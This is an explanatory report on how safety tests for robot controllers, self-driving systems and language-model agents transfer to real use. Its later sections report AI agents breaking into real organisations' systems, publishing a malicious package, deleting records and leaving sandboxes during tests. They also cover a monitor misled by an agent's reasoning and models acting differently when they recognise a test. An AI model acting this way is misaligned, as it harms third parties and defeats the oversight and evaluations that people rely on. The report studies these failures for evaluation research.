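FPO's policies were also dangerous. In a task where the robot pushes a ball into a goal, FPO learned to hit the table hard and trap the ball, which the simulator's contact physics rewarded. The policy succeeded in 91.1% of simulated episodes and 20% of real ones. In another task, the robot twisted a light bulb so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. A success rate counts these as ordinary failures and would not include damage done during a successful attempt.

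SCORE did better because it could choose only actions that the base policy, trained on real data, could already produce, or actions close to them. This restriction also limits what the robot can learn. When Yu and colleagues tried to adapt a cup-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, the attempt failed because the base policy had no pinching grip to build on.

### When the simulated costs are all alike

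A ranking of constrained algorithms by simulated cost can fail to hold on real machines because the algorithms are all trained to meet the same cost limit. Their policies may finish with nearly the same simulated cost, in which case the remaining differences are mostly noise.

This happened in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026), which trained five kinds of agent in one set of simulated conditions and "deployed" them in 64 others. One task was Safety Gym's PointGoal2, with a cost limit of 10. In the other, an automated car adjusted its speed behind a human driver, with a cost limit of 20. The nominal agent trained under a single set of physical conditions. *Domain randomisation* means training across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. The robust agent trained against deliberately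 falsified observations. The table gives mean costs.

| Method | PointGoal2, training | PointGoal2, deployment | Car, training | Car, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 9.7 | 29.6 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 15.4 | 21.6 |
| Robust | 9.8 | 24.1 | 21.0 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 10.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 16.8 |

On PointGoal2, all five methods met the cost limit in training, but only one did at deployment. The rank correlation between training and deployment costs was zero on PointGoal2 and 0.8 on the driving task, where training costs were more spread out. Han and Feng write that every method met the limits in training, but the robust agent's training cost of 21.0 on the driving task is slightly over the limit.

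Han and Feng's own method uses a neural network to estimate, from experience gathered after deployment, which physical conditions the agent is in. The agent starts cautiously by focusing on the higher costs it predicts, and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. This works only if the real conditions resemble some of those in training, which they state as an assumption. Their "real" environments were also simulated, and they ran the comparison that their own method won.

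### A bound on the real cost

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for the sim-to-real gap, but it usually constrains only the average cost over the randomised simulators. If the real cost is higher than that average, the policy can exceed its budget. *SPiDR* gives a small example in which even a tiny error is enough. An agent chooses between two actions that lead to a rewarding but costly state with probabilities 0.55 and 0.5 in simulation. The budget allows exactly 0.55, so training selects the riskier action. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher, so the chosen action exceeds the budget at 0.6, while the other would have met it at 0.55. More accurate simulators reduce the excess, but don't remove it if the policy uses the whole budget in simulation.

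The developers of SPiDR prove how large the excess can be. If $p^*$ is the real dynamics and $\hat p_\xi$ is a simulator with random parameters $\xi$, the policy's expected real cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi,p^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_C(\pi,\hat p_\xi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Costs are discounted, so a cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. $D$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ limits how quickly the future cost on the real machine can change as the state changes.

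For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, $L$ is 2 units of cost per metre, and the simulator misplaces the robot by an average of 1 mm per step. The extra term is $99 \times 2 \times 0.001$, or about 0.2. If the average error is 5 cm per step, the extra term is 9.9.

The inner average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Errors in how the simulator models skidding therefore add nothing to the bound for a car that never drives fast enough to skid. A designer can make transfer safer by improving the simulator or by training the policy to stay where the simulator is accurate.

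SPiDR does the latter. Nobody can calculate the mismatch without real data, so the algorithm asks several randomised simulators to predict the next state and uses the variance $v(s,a)$ of their predictions instead. During training, it replaces the cost $c(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight, and keeps the total of this larger cost within the budget. If $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the true mismatch term, the policy meets the budget in reality.

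The simulators may agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all leave out a loose wheel. The theorem supporting SPiDR assumes that reality lies close to the randomised simulators, and it still leaves an error term that disagreement between them does not measure. In one simulated race-car test, though, every training simulator omitted tyre forces, and SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the safety limit when the researchers added them. Its penalty for disagreement may help against a shared error by making the car drive more slowly.

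### A race car and a walking robot

The researchers then tested policies on two real machines. One was a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy, so harder impacts incurred higher costs. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint came close to the end of its range, because extreme movements can make the legs strike each other.

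Each policy ran five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety constraint in simulation but clearly broke it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the other policies often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, replacing the underlying learning algorithm with PPO gave the same pattern.

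This is direct evidence that a policy that passes a safety test in simulation can fail on a real machine, and that penalizing uncertain actions can prevent this. The evidence that SPiDR's policies are reliably safe is weaker. If a policy failed in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no failures in five runs and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. SPiDR also still constrains an average rather than the worst case.

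The penalty weight $\lambda$ also needed some tuning on the real system. The researchers recommend starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. They describe SPiDR as safe on first contact with the real system, which holds if the starting weight is large enough. Choosing such a weight requires some knowledge of how inaccurate the simulator is.

Two simpler remedies worked less well on the car. Training it with a budget of 7.5, or even zero, reduced the real cost but left it above the limit. The zero-budget result was partly a failure of training, because the algorithm could not find a policy that met that budget even in simulation. In the simulated version, the policies still broke the constraint when the researchers widened the range of throttle strengths in domain randomisation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Wider randomisation changes the average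 over simulators but doesn't necessarily make the agent avoid actions with uncertain results.

### A guide for an agent that keeps learning

SPiDR's policies stop learning when they leave the simulator. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) study an agent that keeps learning. They train a *guide* in a controlled environment to move around without breaking the cost constraint, then use it to protect a *student* that learns a task in another environment. The student acts until an unsafe step occurs, and the guide controls the rest of the episode.

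To prepare the guide for different physics, Zubia and colleagues disturb its actions during training. One version mixes each action with random noise, and another mixes it with the action of an adversary that tries to raise the cost. A third version rewards the guide for varying its behaviour. Guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower costs in the worst environments without losing overall performance, and some let a student learn with no violations.

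Zubia and colleagues prove that if the target environment's possible dynamics are limited in range, there is a distance $\delta$ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the training environment is also safe in the target. The proof takes $\delta$ to be the largest difference between the training dynamics and the target's possible dynamics, so the theorem shows little more than that a guide that is safe in a wide enough range of conditions will be safe in the real ones. A designer still has to find out how wide the range must be and how strong a disturbance covers it. Zubia and colleagues note that theory links disturbance strength to $\delta$ only in special cases, so they test different strengths by experiment.

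Also, the theorem applies to the guide, not the student. The guide takes over only after the first unsafe step, so it can limit long violations, such as a robot staying in a hazard zone, but can't prevent an immediately fatal collision.

### Certifying a new policy with data from the old one

A designer could decide whether to install a policy that looks promising in simulation by trying it on the real machine, but that takes the risk the designer wants to avoid. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess proposed a test, called Dejavu, that uses data from a safe policy already running. The new policy does not act in the real environment until it has passed.

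Their method uses importance sampling, as Feng and colleagues did with simulated traffic, but here the weights correct for a change of policy. If the old policy brakes half of the time in some state and the new one brakes 60% of the time, each recorded braking step gets a weight of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. In general, for an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$J_C(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \rho_t\, c_t\right], \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

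The safety test averages over real episodes of the old policy, weighting each by how likely it is under the new policy relative to the old one. The real physics affects both policies in the same way, so it cancels out of the weights and doesn't need to be known. The formula doesn't use the simulator either, so a poor simulator doesn't make the test more likely to pass an unsafe policy, though training in one may produce policies that rarely pass.

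The test then needs an upper confidence bound on this average. An ordinary 95% bound is valid only if the tester fixes the amount of data in advance. A tester who checks it after every few episodes, and stops as soon as it looks good, gives luck many chances. Dejavu avoids this with a bound based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the new policy's cost is below the limit. After scaling the weighted cost of each episode to a value $Y_n$ between 0 and 1, and the limit to $m$, the gambler's capital changes by

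$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + b_n(m - Y_n)\big),$$

where $b_n$ is a bet chosen before seeing episode $n$. If the true average cost is $m$ or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, reaching 20 units at any time is therefore good evidence that the policy is within the limit. With $m = 0.2$, a constant bet of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 in every episode, the capital grows by 5% per episode and passes 20 after 62 episodes.

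Companies replace their policies repeatedly, and each test adds some chance of a mistake. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues developed *high-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI), which installs a new policy only if a confidence bound clears a threshold. Its guarantee covers one test at a time, so if each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64%. Tangri and Calliess instead divide a fixed total risk over all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. Dejavu also reuses a successful test's share of the risk for later tests, so that they don't become impossibly strict.

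### Whether the certificate's assumptions hold

The guarantee requires a known maximum cost per step, a safe starting policy, and independent episodes in an environment whose physics doesn't change. Developers also can't test a candidate policy on the same data from the current policy that they used to train or select it. The hardest condition to meet is that the weights must stay below a known cap. If a new policy makes the recorded action 0.1% more likely at each of 1,000 steps, the weight reaches 2.7, which is about the cap in Tangri and Calliess's experiments. At 1% per step, the weight would be about 21,000. Dejavu therefore works best for policies that differ only slightly from the current one, and its training procedure penalises larger differences.

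The algorithm reduces any weight above the cap to the cap, which can make the new policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess measure this effect by the average weight after capping, which would be 1 if the cap never applied. The table shows the results in their three test environments. The fourth column is the largest underestimate of cost that the theory allows, calculated as if the lost weight were the same at every step.

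| Environment | Cost limit | Average weight | Possible underestimate | Real episodes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 5 | 0.80 | 20 | 9,570 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 0.92 | 8 | 8,650 |
| Frozen lake with icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 8,000 |

The actual error may be much smaller, because this calculation assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing. But the assumption behind the formal guarantee did not fully hold in any environment, and on HalfCheetah the possible error is four times the cost limit.

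Over 20 training runs per environment, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowed total risk of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but hardly improved its starting policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often used policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR was safe without using any recorded data, but its penalty weight had to be tuned for each environment.

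The "real" environments were modified simulators. For instance, the target HalfCheetah had motors 10% to 30% stronger than in training, and PointGoal's commands took effect one step late. Using simulators let Tangri and Calliess check each installed policy with at least 256 extra episodes, which would be slow and possibly dangerous on a real machine. It also meant the experiments had no sensor faults or worn parts, and each environment stayed the same throughout a run. Tangri and Calliess list changing conditions as future work.

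The amount of data looks manageable for some robots. If an episode takes a minute, 9,570 episodes take less than a week, and they can be recorded while the robot does its normal work under the old policy. But the old policy has to vary its actions, because if it always takes the same action in a given state, the records contain no information about the alternatives.

Like the standard benchmarks, the test limits only expected cost. It also uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same cost at the start. A policy could therefore pass and still become dangerous in the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Because the episodes end, a designer who cares equally about every step could use a discount factor of 1, but the total cost could then be larger and the test would need more data.

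### Driving scores and road records

Self-driving cars allow a large-scale comparison of tests with reality because companies record their crashes, but the research benchmarks don't test cars on real roads. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that real driving is *closed-loop*, meaning that a car's earlier actions, including its mistakes, affect what it meets next. Researchers can't safely let an unproven system make those mistakes in traffic, so they run closed-loop tests in simulation. Bench2Drive, now the usual choice for systems that drive directly from camera images, has 220 simulated routes, each with one unusual situation.

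Tests on recorded road data are easier, but usually *open-loop*. The system proposes a path for each recorded scene without driving it, so it never has to recover from its own errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores from one such benchmark, NAVSIM, with closed-loop scores from Bench2Drive. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight systems with complete results. NAVSIM's score for progress along the route predicted closed-loop performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for its collision-avoidance score was only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems.

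The study compares the collision score with overall closed-loop performance, so the low figure doesn't show that the score fails to predict collisions. Very cautious systems ranked highly on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. This shows that a good overall ranking can hide differences in how the benchmarks score caution. Because the study compares only benchmarks, even a perfect correlation would not show how the systems would behave on a road.

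Newer tests reduce the difference between recordings and real driving. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions so that a car can leave the original path and still receive realistic views. However, according to *Comfortably Stuck*, HUGSIM scores the path the system planned instead of the path the car drove. A system that plans well but steers badly could therefore look safer than it is.

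*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the agent share the road. The developers tested it in HUGSIM, in a newer version of NAVSIM and in their own simulator, Gigapixel. The Gigapixel score is the share of routes completed minus the shares with a collision or a departure from the road, with a minimum of zero. A system that completes 95% of routes and crashes on 5% therefore scores 0.90, the same as one that completes 90% and never crashes. These tests show whether the agent's skills carry over to more realistic images and recorded situations, but they don't measure its crash rate on public roads.

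Waymo's low rate of serious crashes compared with human drivers is strong evidence about the safety of its service. But it doesn't validate any of these benchmarks, because it doesn't compare simulated results with real ones. It also reflects a complete system of sensors, software and operating rules, so it can't show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would perform by itself. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues estimated crash rates for Autoware, but they used simulations and test tracks, and Autoware is mainly conventional driving software.

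To test a simulator against the road, a company would have to publish the crash rate it predicts for a software release before installing that release, then report the actual rate over the following miles. It would be best to start with minor collisions, which are common enough to compare the two rates within a few million miles. Repeating the test over several releases would show whether the simulator ranks them correctly as well as whether it predicts each one's crash rate. Even then, the result might not hold for fatal crashes, which can have different causes.

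## Tests of language-model agents and their conduct in use

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it act on a computer. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each command is an action, and each assignment is an episode, which may take hours. Developers now train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, often in simulated environments. The questions about unsafe states, rare failures and transfer to real use therefore apply to these agents too, and are harder to answer.

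Harm done by language-model agents is difficult to score automatically. Safety Gym's software tracks where the hazards are and outputs a numerical cost when the robot enters one, but an ordinary computer produces no such number when an agent deletes the wrong records. A person or another language model has to read the record of the run, called a transcript, and judge it. Evaluators often use a language model because transcripts are long and numerous.

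Designers also can't list the unsafe states in advance. A command that is harmless on a practice server may be a crime on a stranger's server. The difference is who owns the machine and what the owner has permitted, and the computer's state may not record either.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

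### How testers label an unsafe action

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results from three tests that it has since made a standard part of its pre-release checks. In each test, a language model acts as an auditor, simulating the agent's surroundings, including other people, and trying to draw out bad behaviour.

In the capture-the-flag test, a cybersecurity exercise, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data that it can reach only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The sandbox test uses tasks that the agent can't finish without leaving its *sandbox*, the closed-off area where it is supposed to stay, and counts attempts to leave. The last test is a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's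 models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

| Model | Capture-the-flag | Sandbox | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
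| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are closer to a failure probability than to the mean cost used in the standard suites, because harmless runs can't offset a harmful one. They don't measure severity, though, so faking an identity counts as much as breaking into a company.

These tests don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. The auditor looks for failures, as in adversarial search, but the tests don't correct for how rare the situations are. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

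The zeros in the last column are informative only if the test can detect models prone to the attack. There is some evidence that it can, because a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure corresponds to about 50 runs, and if the other models had as many, their true rates could still be as high as 6%.

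Another of the company's tests scores *biased reasoning*, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real, from 1 (best) to 10. Over 60 runs, Mythos 5.1 had a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.6, with a few high outliers. Fifty-six runs scoring 1 and four scoring 10 would give the same median and mean. The average score of the six worst runs, which is the CVaR at 0.1, would show how bad the outliers were.

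### Forecasting failures beyond the test

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording whether one answer was harmful. If the model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, $p$ is 0.001, but a single attempt would probably miss the problem.

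The next step is to find how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Each $p$ becomes a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ should follow

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

when $\psi$ is high. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and converting it back gives the corresponding probability:

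$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

(The paper prints the left-hand formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Since $a$ is negative, $-\log Q_p(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.1%, that factor is 0.75. The table extends this line.

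| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

A deployment of a million queries would then probably include one that produces the harmful answer about once in 18 attempts. Small risks can also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

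Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of only the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

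| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of those misses probably involve very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

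The evidence on agents is thinner. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under many different standing instructions. When no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a small improvement on the log-normal method's 0.18. They caution that these answers might not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

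The method would also take much more computation with a real agent. In most of the chemistry tests, the researchers could calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence without generating any answers. An agent can do the same damage through many different series of commands, so a tester would have to repeat whole assignments. Running 1,000 ten-hour assignments 100 times each would take a million hours of agent time.

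Two assumptions limit the forecasts even for chatbots. The first is that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, but people who attack a model change their approach when one fails. The second is that the straight line continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across about three powers of ten and expect the method to go further, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six, and ten points are little evidence for a line that long.

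### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A September assessment added a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In all four incidents, the instructions stated that the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

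| Model | What happened | What its written reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. | It repeatedly described the internet as simulated. |
| Internal research model | It gained access to one unrelated system. | It took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising that the target was real. |
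| Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. | It recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems. | It mostly treated them as part of the exercise, and it tried several times to abandon the task. |

The research model's decision to stop offers little reassurance, because it was largely luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point in the transcript, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

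In July Anthropic explained the attacks as mistakes by models that took real targets for simulated ones, but by September it no longer accepted this explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still continued the attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. Anthropic therefore attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and released models have safeguards that were switched off in these tests.

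A robot's failures in simulation hurt nobody, but only a network setting separated these agents' tests from real systems. Commands that were part of an exercise inside the test network would be a break-in outside it, so testers have to check their containment as carefully as they check the agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately allowed internet access when it examined Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

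The incidents also exposed a weakness in using language models to label violations. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A robot in Safety Gym cannot lower its recorded cost in a similar way.

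Earlier tests had given little warning of the incidents. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly in environments that reward an agent for stopping when a task is impossible. The other was trained without those environments and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it because staff found it more usable. The company now calls leaving out those environments a mistake. In comparisons of safe-learning algorithms, too, a difference that matters can be smaller than the noise. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5.1, the document released with that model, that after the incidents it also raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low.

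### Agents that recognise a test

Newer models do better in sandbox tests. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). However, Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, and this appeared to affect its behavior in 43% of audit transcripts, according to system-card figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

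Any bound from a finite test assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, extra test runs only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Let $q$ be the share of test runs that the agent recognises, and let $f_{\text{rec}}$ and $f_{\text{unrec}}$ be its failure probabilities in recognised and unrecognised runs. The test then measures

$$\hat f = q f_{\text{rec}} + (1-q) f_{\text{unrec}}.$$

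In real use there is no test to recognise, so $f_{\text{unrec}}$ is the relevant failure rate. If the agent never fails in runs it recognises as tests and the measured failure rate is 3.1%, then $f_{\text{unrec}}$ is 5.4% when $q$ is 43%, and 31% when $q$ is 90%.

A test can also overstate the danger in use if recognising the test makes an agent more reckless. In the capture-the-flag test, every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm included reasoning that treated the situation as fake in some respect. The test does not overstate the danger, however, if the agent also mistakes real systems for a test. Anthropic suspects that training encourages this mistake, because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model's reasoning excused reckless or dishonest behaviour because the setting was simulated, which was true in training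 but not on the internet.

cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. This is a fair criticism, because without such an estimate nobody can tell whether 3.1% is too high or too low. The extent of the awareness is uncertain too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that it may be more common than the company believes.

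Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish both failure rates. If the rates matched, the test results would be a better guide to how the agent behaves in use. The agent could still be dangerous, as Mythos 5 was when it continued its attack after researchers made its environment look more real.
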